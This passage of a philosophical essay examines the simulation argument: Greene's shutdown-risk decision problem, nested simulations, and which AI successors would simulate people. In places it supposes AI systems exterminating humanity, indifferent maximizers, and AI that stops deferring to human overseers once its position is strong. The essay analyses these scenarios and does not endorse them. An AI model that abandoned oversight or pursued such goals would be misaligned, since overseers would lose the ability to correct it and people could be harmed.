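Simulators can leave out most of the physical world, but Bostrom thinks they may have to simulate computers down to their individual logic elements, because people in the simulation can check a computer's results. Today's computers would add almost nothing to the computation required. But if a simulated civilization built a planet-sized computer and ran it for one simulated year, the operators would have to supply about 3 × 10^49 operations. That would be enough to simulate about 3 trillion complete human histories, at the corrected high estimate of 10^37 operations each.

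Greene illustrates the difficulty with someone who uses her computer to simulate herself working at that computer. The simulated computer has to run the same simulation, which contains another computer, and so on. The program therefore never finishes, which Greene calls the hanging problem. Programmers today usually end a program that loops forever or exhausts the machine's resources, because restarting it is simpler and safer than altering it while it runs. Advanced simulators might do the same, especially if they could no longer use an altered history to answer their research question.

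### Margaret's decision

Greene examines the choice through a computer scientist named Margaret, who has written a program that simulates her own past with different starting conditions and chance events. Each simulation takes a few seconds to run but feels like ordinary life to the Margaret inside it. If a simulated Margaret decides to run the program, her simulation ends. Otherwise she lives out a natural lifespan. Margaret has now finished the program and can't tell whether she is the original.

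Greene assigns these values to the outcomes:

- Running the program in base reality is worth 1.
- Running it inside a simulation is worth −1.
- Refraining is worth 0 in either case.

His version has millions of simulations, but 1,000 are enough to show the problem. All the Margarets have the same evidence and the same reasons, so suppose they all decide alike. If they run the program, one original gains 1 and 1,000 simulated Margarets lose 1 each. The average is:

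(1 − 1,000) / 1,001 ≈ −0.998

If they refrain, there are no simulations, and the only Margaret gets 0.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the outcomes we should expect if we learn that we have performed it. By this standard, Margaret should refrain, since 0 is better than −0.998. Her choice can't change whether she is simulated, but running the program would be very strong evidence that she is.

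Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, given the agent's current beliefs about everything she can't affect. If q is Margaret's probability that she is in a simulation, running the program is worth:

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

This is positive when q is below one half, but q depends on what she expects to do. If she is sure she will refrain, she can infer that the original refrained too and that no simulations exist, so q is close to 0 and running the program looks safe. As she becomes inclined to run it, q rises towards 1,000/1,001 and running it looks fatal. The other option therefore looks better whichever one she settles on.

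Greene notes that on some accounts, causal decision theory therefore recommends neither option. He still thinks running the program is irrational, and compares it to a case by the philosopher Andy Egan. In that case, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he believes only a psychopath would press it. Even if he is confident he isn't one, pressing the button seems foolish.

If Margaret expects not to write the program, for reasons the original would share, she can also conclude that she is not simulated. She then has little reason to write it.

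### From Margaret to a civilization

Margaret knows that her simulators will shut her down, whereas a real civilization could only suspect that its simulators would. Greene replies that suspicion is enough reason to abstain, because the harm of destroying our world would be many times greater than the benefit of ancestor simulations. He relies on what he calls the scientific-conduct premise, that running an experiment is irrational unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us.

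Greene's example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Before it opened, some people feared that its collisions would create dangerous microscopic black holes. A safety group concluded that the collisions posed no threat. Greene argues that if the group had found even a 0.001 percent chance of disaster, the research could have continued only if the rewards were extreme and safer research could not provide them.

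The same reasoning applies to ancestor simulations. If losing the world is a million times as bad as running the simulations is good, they are worth running only when the chance that running them gets the world shut down is below about one in a million.

The operators might allow a few levels of simulation before they stopped any. Most simulated civilizations would still be at the last permitted level, where starting another simulation would be fatal. If every civilization ran 1,000 simulations and the operators allowed three levels, the third level would have a billion worlds and the first two only about a million combined, so 99.9 percent of simulated worlds would be at the last level.

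### Simulations that breed

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* extends the danger to simulators whose own simulations cause no immediate trouble. A civilization that wants to run ancestor simulations should expect some of the people in them to want to run their own, and so on at each level. Because resources are finite, this can't go on forever, and eventually someone will start a "back-breaking" simulation, one more than the computer in base reality can support.

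Suppose each civilization runs only ten simulations and the base computer has room for a million worlds. The first five levels would contain about 111,000 worlds, and the computer would run out of room at the sixth. A decision at the fifth level to run simulations could therefore destroy a civilization at the first. Other simulators might also shut it down earlier to protect themselves.

The article concludes that the second alternative is "highly probable". It adds that cheaper computers would not make simulation safe, because a civilization that might be simulated can measure only the resources in its own world. A computer that seems to have plenty of spare capacity may be running on another that has almost none.

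Torres (2014), in *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, points out that simulated worlds also inherit every danger to the worlds that run them. A war that destroys a computer ends all the simulations on it, including those nested inside others. If each world had an independent 1 percent chance of destruction in some period, a civilization with ten worlds above it would face a risk of about 10 percent from them alone. Abstaining would not remove this risk, and at most would give a civilization some evidence that there are no worlds above it.

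### Whether abstaining would make a civilization safer

The argument assumes that operators would object to ancestor simulations more than to other uses of a simulated computer. Greene defends this assumption by saying that a machine that proves theorems or simulates happy minds needs a limited, predictable amount of computation, while nested simulations can multiply without limit. But a simulated planet-sized computer performs at most 10^42 operations per simulated second, whatever program it runs, and any worlds nested inside it have to share that capacity.

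If operators might shut down a simulated civilization because its ancestor simulations use too much computing power, they would have a similar reason to shut it down for using equally powerful computers for anything else. A civilization that has already built many of these computers and survived would add little danger by running ancestor simulations on some of them. A civilization too frightened to build them would also have to give up nearly everything else it could do with them.

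Operators could also slow a simulation down instead of ending it, and its inhabitants would not notice. If they gave a simulated planet-sized computer only a millionth of the capacity of a real one, each simulated second would take about 12 days. They could also cap a civilization's computing power or, as Bostrom suggests, end the civilization without killing the people in it. Researchers who wanted to know what happens when a civilization starts running simulations would have to let it continue. These possibilities reduce the danger, but by Greene's standard it would have to be exceedingly small.

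Many simulations might also end regardless of what their inhabitants did. Turchin and colleagues expect operators to stop a simulation once it has served its purpose, and they think most kinds, apart from those meant to resurrect the dead, would last at most a few hundred more years. If a simulation made to study the First World War is set to end in 1950, its inhabitants can't prolong it by abstaining.

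### How simulators could avoid Margaret's problem

Simulators might also escape the argument by setting an early end date. Suppose Margaret sets every simulation to stop when its Margaret turns 20, long before she could write the program. Then no simulated Margaret faces the decision. If all Margarets adopt this policy, the one deciding whether to run the program knows she is the original, and running it is worth 1.

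Greene objects that if we programmed our simulations to end before their inhabitants could start their own, we would have evidence that our own simulators had done the same. That would worry a 19-year-old Margaret, who might want to bind her older self never to run the program, but not the older Margaret, who has already passed the cut-off.

A mature civilization could reason in the same way. It could run a million histories that all ended in 1950. Almost everyone who seemed to live in the 1940s would then be simulated, but every civilization able to run simulations would be in base reality. The inference from "we can run ancestor simulations" to "we are probably in one" works only if simulators let histories continue until the simulated people can run simulations themselves. Some simulators might do so, for example to study the arrival of advanced AI, so some danger would remain.

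Direct proof of being in base reality would remove the fear, but Greene argues that no experiment could provide it, because a simulation could include any result we observe. Bostrom adds that simulators could fake measurements in ways we could not detect. Without such proof, a civilization would have to rely on reasoning about what simulators are likely to do.

### If everyone abstains

If every civilization in base reality is too afraid to run ancestor simulations, there are no simulated civilizations, and no civilization is in danger of being shut down. A civilization that knew this could safely run simulations. This is Margaret's instability on a larger scale. If civilizations don't treat their own choices as evidence about what others do, this instability limits how far fear can reduce the number of simulations.

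Suppose again that losing the world is a million times as bad as running simulations is good. Civilizations would abstain as long as more than about one in a million of those facing the choice were in simulations that the operators would shut down. If the share fell below that, the next civilization would have a reason to go ahead. Fear would therefore not prevent all simulations, but it might keep them so rare that the second alternative would still be true. It would not limit the number of simulated histories that ended before anyone in them faced the choice.

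Dainton suggests that people might ban simulations out of a different fear, in order to stay confident that their own lives are real. His future citizens worry that they are already simulated, even if nobody ever shuts them down. A ban could give them evidence that they are not, since it would suggest that other civilizations ban simulations too. But it could not make a simulated life real, so someone who judged a ban only by its effects would have no reason to support it for reassurance.

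### Simulators who ignore the danger

Some people would take the risk. They might expect the operators to move them somewhere better when their simulation ended, or care little about the end of a simulated world if life continued elsewhere. Greene replies that we can't predict the operators' morals well enough to rely on being rescued. He accepts that reckless individuals could become a problem if the technology became easy to use, but says the same is true of nuclear weapons. A civilization that can't control dangerous technologies will probably destroy itself before it matures.

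*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* also argues that mature civilizations probably wouldn't be reckless. With climate change and nuclear weapons, each country may gain by continuing regardless of what the others do, but a civilization that fears being shut down has a reason to stop running ancestor simulations even if others continue. The article treats the survival of mature civilizations as some evidence that they take such dangers seriously.

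A civilization's survival is weak evidence that it is cautious about being shut down. A civilization in base reality that is careless with nuclear weapons may destroy itself, but ignoring the risk of shutdown does it no harm, because nobody can shut it down. The choices of civilizations in base reality also determine whether any simulations exist.

Fear of being shut down might also fade after someone runs the first ancestor simulation. According to the article, running a simulation successfully is evidence against being in a world whose operators forbid it. If one enthusiast started an ancestor simulation and the world continued, others could rule out operators who shut down such worlds immediately. They would still have to worry about operators who act more slowly and about simulations that create more simulations, but they would have less reason to abstain.

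## How the values of AI successors bear on the answer

A ban, a danger or a better use for computers can prevent ancestor simulations only by influencing whoever controls the computers. In many mature civilizations, that may be an AI successor, meaning one or more AI systems that decide, with or without humans, how the civilization uses its resources. Which motives and objections matter would then depend on what the AI values.

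### When humans are extinct but a civilization survives

If a civilization of AI systems exterminated humanity, took its place and reached maturity, it would count towards f_P, the fraction of civilizations in Bostrom's formula that survive to maturity. The first of his three alternatives might still seem to be true, because the abstract of his 2003 paper words it as a claim that the human species will very probably go extinct before it reaches maturity. Whether the AI civilization ran ancestor simulations would bear on the second alternative, and humans would count as its forebears because they built it.

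The formula must count a civilization as surviving when AI systems replace its founders, or it will give wrong answers. Suppose AI systems replace the founders in one human-level civilization in ten, the other nine die out, and each AI simulates 1,000 histories of the species it replaced. There are then 100 simulated histories for every real one, so about 99 percent of people live in simulations. If the replaced civilizations counted as extinct, f_P would be zero, and the formula would put the share of people in simulations at zero.

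Bostrom argues that if almost no civilizations mature, humanity will almost certainly fail to mature too. But humanity could die out while other civilizations matured, and Turchin and colleagues point out that those civilizations, or their AI systems, could still simulate people like us. They add that inevitable human extinction would be evidence that other civilizations are fragile too, since only a very general cause could make extinction inevitable.

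An AI might also kill everyone and then break down before it matured. That would count towards the first alternative.

### Opposite conclusions from the same risk

In *Linking simulation argument to the AI risk*, Ćirković (2015) notes that Bostrom formulated the simulation argument without reference to AI or its dangers. He argues that the link between the argument and AI risk makes it less likely that we live in a simulation, in a range of plausible scenarios. He concludes that people should give higher priority to "traditional" threats to humanity's survival, such as the misuse of biotechnology, nuclear winter and supervolcanoes.

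AI could make ancestor simulations rarer by destroying civilizations before they mature, or by taking them over and then choosing not to run simulations. Only AI systems that reach maturity and make that choice would support the simulation argument's second alternative, that mature civilizations run few or no ancestor simulations.

In the forum discussion *How does AI risk affect the simulation hypothesis*, a commenter reports the view that people who worry more about AI should also think it more likely that we live in a simulation, because they expect a superintelligence able to run simulations. But an AI that can run simulations also needs a reason to run them. Another commenter thinks almost all the reasons an AI might have would come from humans having "taught them well", and that curiosity alone would not lead an AI to use much computing power on simulating the past. The reply is that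 even an AI with goals unlike ours would simulate the past to predict what other AI systems are like.

*On singularities and simulations* (Dainton, 2012) considers AI systems that design ever more intelligent successors and gain the power to sustain enormous virtual worlds. These systems might create virtual lives for entertainment or scientific experiments if moral scruples did not stop them. According to the introduction to the same journal issue (Awret, 2012), Dainton concludes that the chance we already live in a virtual world may be a good deal higher than it seems.

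These writers disagree partly because they imagine AI systems with different goals. Comparing five kinds of AI successor shows how much those goals matter.

### An AI that empowers many people

An AI might leave most resources to humans and let them pursue their own tastes. Hanson proposes that humans could protect their position through legal contracts with AI systems. Chalmers doubts this, because humans may have little to offer a far more powerful system, and it may have little reason to respect human law. But humans would not need to bargain for their share if developers managed to build an AI whose goal was to empower people.

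People's present desires are a better guide in this case than in any other. Some citizens would be historians, some would miss people who had died, and some would want to know what 2002 was like. If ten billion people shared one planet-sized computer for a year, each would have enough computing time to simulate about 300 complete human histories. If one person in a million used 1 percent of their share to simulate the human past with conscious people in it, together they would run 30,000 histories. If a tenth of human-level civilizations reached maturity (f_P = 0.1) and more than one in 3,000 of those did the same, simulated people would be the majority.

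Most of these simulations would probably depict periods that are well documented or that living people remember. The AI might also let people use their computers as they liked but forbid them to create anyone who would suffer, much as governments let parents run their households but forbid them to beat their children. Historians would then have to simulate gentler histories or use models that aren't conscious.

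### An AI that enforces one considered morality

An AI might instead enforce a single moral view that humans had reached after long reflection. If that view condemned creating anyone who would suffer, there would be no ancestor simulations. If it allowed simulations of gentler histories, there could be trillions. A duty to resurrect the dead would require one simulation of everyone who has ever lived. A total utilitarian AI would probably fill its computers with happier people instead.

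We should be cautious about predicting that long reflection would lead wiser beings to condemn ancestor simulations, or to approve of them, because we may be tempted to assume that such beings would share our own moral opinions. Chalmers noticed a similar temptation when the AI researcher Murray Shanahan suggested that superintelligent beings might see philosophical questions in an entirely new way, but gave them the views he himself found most congenial. Chalmers joked that, by the same reasoning, they would all be dualists like him, and said they would more likely have insights that nobody has anticipated.

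Someone would also have to build this AI before a less scrupulous one took control. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a related system, an "AI Nanny" with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, which would stop anyone from building a more intelligent AI until people understood the risks. Chalmers objects that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary AI would probably exist before the nanny was ready. An AI designed to enforce a moral code could face the same problem.

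### An AI that is indifferent to people

A paperclip maximizer would simulate people only if this led to more paperclips, most plausibly by helping it predict rivals. *Our Reality* suggests that such an AI would pay special attention to civilizations that arose early in the history of the universe. An AI that starts expanding early ends up with more space, so other AI systems are more likely to meet it. If human civilization is early, it would be a natural subject for these simulations.

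The simulations would concentrate on the years when a species builds its AI. Prinz thinks simulators would probably destroy us before we created a superintelligence that could threaten them. Chalmers replies that most simulations will probably run unobserved, with safeguards to keep anything from leaking out, and so would pose little danger to the simulators. A paperclip maximizer might still end the simulations once it had the information it ran them to get.

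Suppose the AI runs a million simulations of one century, each with nine billion people. If everyone in them were conscious, the simulations would contain as much human life as about 180,000 complete human histories. But most of the simulations might use unconscious models of people. If only one in 1,000 were detailed enough for its inhabitants to be conscious, the total would fall to about 180 histories of conscious life. If a tenth of civilizations reach maturity (f_P = 0.1), simulated people would then be the majority only if more than one mature civilization in 18 ran a similar set of simulations.

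### An AI that values human-like lives but has no scruples

An AI that learned from human stories and conversations might come to value drama, lifelike behaviour or people's approval without caring whether the people it simulates suffer. It would then have a motive to create simulated people and no moral reason not to do so.

In his later article on natural evil, Dainton describes Iain Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, in which machines sustain virtual hells of billions of conscious inhabitants. Creators could be less cruel than this and still produce a world like ours. Dainton thinks beings who were less than perfectly good might create worlds for research, amusement or art, and might have enough spare time to make vast numbers of them.

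Even if very few AI systems were like this, they could create most of the people like us. Suppose one mature civilization in a billion had such an AI, and that it controlled a million planet-sized computers for a million years and used a millionth of their computing time to simulate lives like ours. If f_P were 0.1, there would be about 300 million simulated histories for every real one.

However, the AI might prefer lives very unlike ours. Humans evolved to like ripe fruit, and now they make sweets sweeter than any fruit. Similarly, an AI that wanted as much approval as possible would get more of it from minds that did nothing but approve than from simulated medieval farmers. It could create more conscious minds than any other kind of AI without running any ancestor simulations.

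### An AI that defers to other superintelligences

An AI might also be guided by what it thinks other superintelligences want. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses the term "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilizations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists because there are several ways one could. For example, the universe may be infinite and contain countless advanced civilizations, or we may live in a simulation that a simulator created.

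The host might have norms, as clubs and countries do, and Bostrom gives both prudential and moral reasons for an AI to follow them. Other members of the host might treat the things the AI cares about better or worse depending on how they predict it will behave, even if they can never reach the AI itself. The AI might also think it owes the host some deference, as a guest follows the rules of a house even when they seem odd.

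Members of the host could come to share norms because they developed similarly and ended up with similar values. Members with different values could instead coordinate by predicting one another's choices. Bostrom adds that even members in conflict might support a common norm, just as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to end the war.

A norm against ancestor simulations could be the common cause that the second alternative needs, since civilizations that never met might all follow it. But Bostrom does not say that the host has such a norm. He says its natural members could presumably run vast numbers of human-like histories, and that norms may let each member use some of its resources for its own purposes. If those purposes could include simulating history, a very small share of resources would be enough to make simulated people the majority.

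A norm against simulations would also weaken the case for believing in the host. Bostrom counts the possibility that we live in a simulation as one of the main reasons to think a host exists. If nearly everyone obeyed a norm against creating people like us, very few would simulate such people, and belief in the host would have to rest on other grounds, such as the size of the universe.

A superintelligence might also get the norms wrong, because it would have to infer them without hearing from the host. If one mature civilization in 10,000 mistakenly concluded that the host permitted ancestor simulations and ran them on one planet-sized computer for a year, there would be about 30 million simulated histories for every real one.

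Bostrom accepts that prudential reasons for compliance might depend on uncertainty that later disappears. People who don't know whether they will be rich or poor have a selfish reason to support fair rules, but they may lose it once they find out. Similarly, an AI might stop deferring once it learned how strong its position was. *What can we say about the cosmic host* questions the idea more generally, arguing that assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens want, and about whether they think alike, need better support.

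### The five cases compared

The table assumes that the AI successor comes from a species like ours.

| What the AI values | Are people like us simulated? | How many? | Which period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowering many people | Probably, unless it forbids them to create people who suffer | Tens of thousands of histories, or far more | Mostly well-recorded or remembered times |
| One considered human morality | Depends on the morality | None, one history or trillions | Any, probably with less suffering |
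| A goal indifferent to people | Only if useful, and perhaps without consciousness | As many as the information is worth | Mostly the years before advanced AI |
| Human-like lives, without scruples | Possibly, but the lives may be very unlike ours | Possibly the most of all | Real or invented, whichever it prefers |
| Norms it expects other superintelligences to hold | Depends on the norms | None, or as many as the norms allow | Unknown |

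### Whether concentrated power favours abstention

Bostrom mentions the risk that a few members of a civilization might run ancestor simulations against its wider interests. An AI successor could remove this risk by making all the decisions itself or by leaving them to copies that share its values.

Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of preferring not to run ancestor simulations, and it sends identical copies of itself to ten trillion stars. There is then an 80 percent chance that none of the copies runs simulations and a 20 percent chance that all of them do. If each star instead had an independent owner with the same 80 percent chance of abstaining, about two trillion owners would almost certainly run simulations. Copying therefore makes complete abstention much more likely, but it doesn't change the expected number of stars with simulations.

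Copies might also come to disagree. Awret describes Chalmers's distinction between "Humean" AI systems, whose values do not depend on their intelligence, and "Kantian" ones, which can revise their values through reasoning. Awret says most AI researchers lean towards the Humean view. Copies with fixed values would be more likely to stay in agreement across great distances than copies that revised their values, which might disagree after a million years of separate reasoning unless it led them all to the same conclusion.

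Even if power is concentrated within each civilization, different civilizations would need a common cause to make the same choice. In one possibility Bostrom mentions, developers fail to give AI systems the values they intended, and almost all of these failures produce the same goal, even in different civilizations, for reasons nobody yet understands. Nearly all of the resulting AI systems might then abstain from simulating people if that goal gave them no reason to do so, or simulate people if the goal was something close to human life.

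Shared failures would also have to be extremely common to make the second alternative true. Suppose that 99 percent of mature civilizations end up with the same indifferent AI, which runs no conscious simulations. In half of the remaining 1 percent, the AI empowers people, and each of these civilizations simulates 30,000 histories, as in the earlier example. If one in ten civilizations reaches maturity (f_P = 0.1), there would still be 15 simulated histories for every real one.

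### Whether indifference removes the moral barrier

*Our Reality* treats the suffering in our world as some evidence that, if we are in a simulation, people did not make it for entertainment or to study their ancestors. Many people would consider it immoral to create a simulation containing such suffering, but a paperclip maximizer would not care. The suffering is a reason to think that any simulators we have are indifferent to it, but it does not suggest that indifferent AI systems run many simulations. We would also expect to see suffering if nobody were simulating us.

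An AI without scruples also lacks most of the reasons people have for simulating their ancestors. It has no dead relatives to miss, and it doesn't enjoy visiting the past. It may be less willing to use computing power for anything except its main goal. Bostrom observes that humans would much prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a 1 percent chance of getting 100. He considers the possibility that AI systems with unintended goals are more likely to want as much as they can get.

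If moral objections stop half of those who want to run ancestor simulations, removing the objections can at most double the number who run them. Removing the desire as well could reduce that number to almost nothing. But if moral objections stop 999 in every 1,000, removing them could increase the number a thousandfold. Indifferent AI therefore weakens the second alternative most if moral objections would otherwise have stopped nearly everyone.

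Suppose that 90 percent of mature civilizations abstain on moral grounds and the other 10 percent have indifferent AI successors. One in ten of those AI systems finds conscious simulations useful, and each that does runs the equivalent of 180 histories. If a tenth of civilizations reach maturity (f_P = 0.1), about 15 percent of people would live in simulations. So simulated people might not be rare even if all the other civilizations agreed on moral grounds not to create them.

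### What developers ask of their models

Nobody can examine the values of a superintelligence yet, but AI developers have begun to publish the values they want their current models to have. In 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its language model Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to take account of the interests of people and of non-human beings that matter morally. It also wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the present period of AI development.

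A successor that kept both a concern for conscious beings and a deference to human overseers might object to simulating a plague, but it would not secretly sabotage the project if its overseers went ahead. Whether the simulation ran would then depend partly on what they wanted. If the AI later stopped deferring to them, its concern for conscious beings would matter more.

Anthropic's constitution is very weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. It describes the values Anthropic intends, which training may not produce. Other developers may choose different values, and later AI systems may revise the values they start with. Concern for other minds also does not determine which simulations an AI would run. It could lead one AI not to simulate the fourteenth century at all and another to simulate it without the plague.
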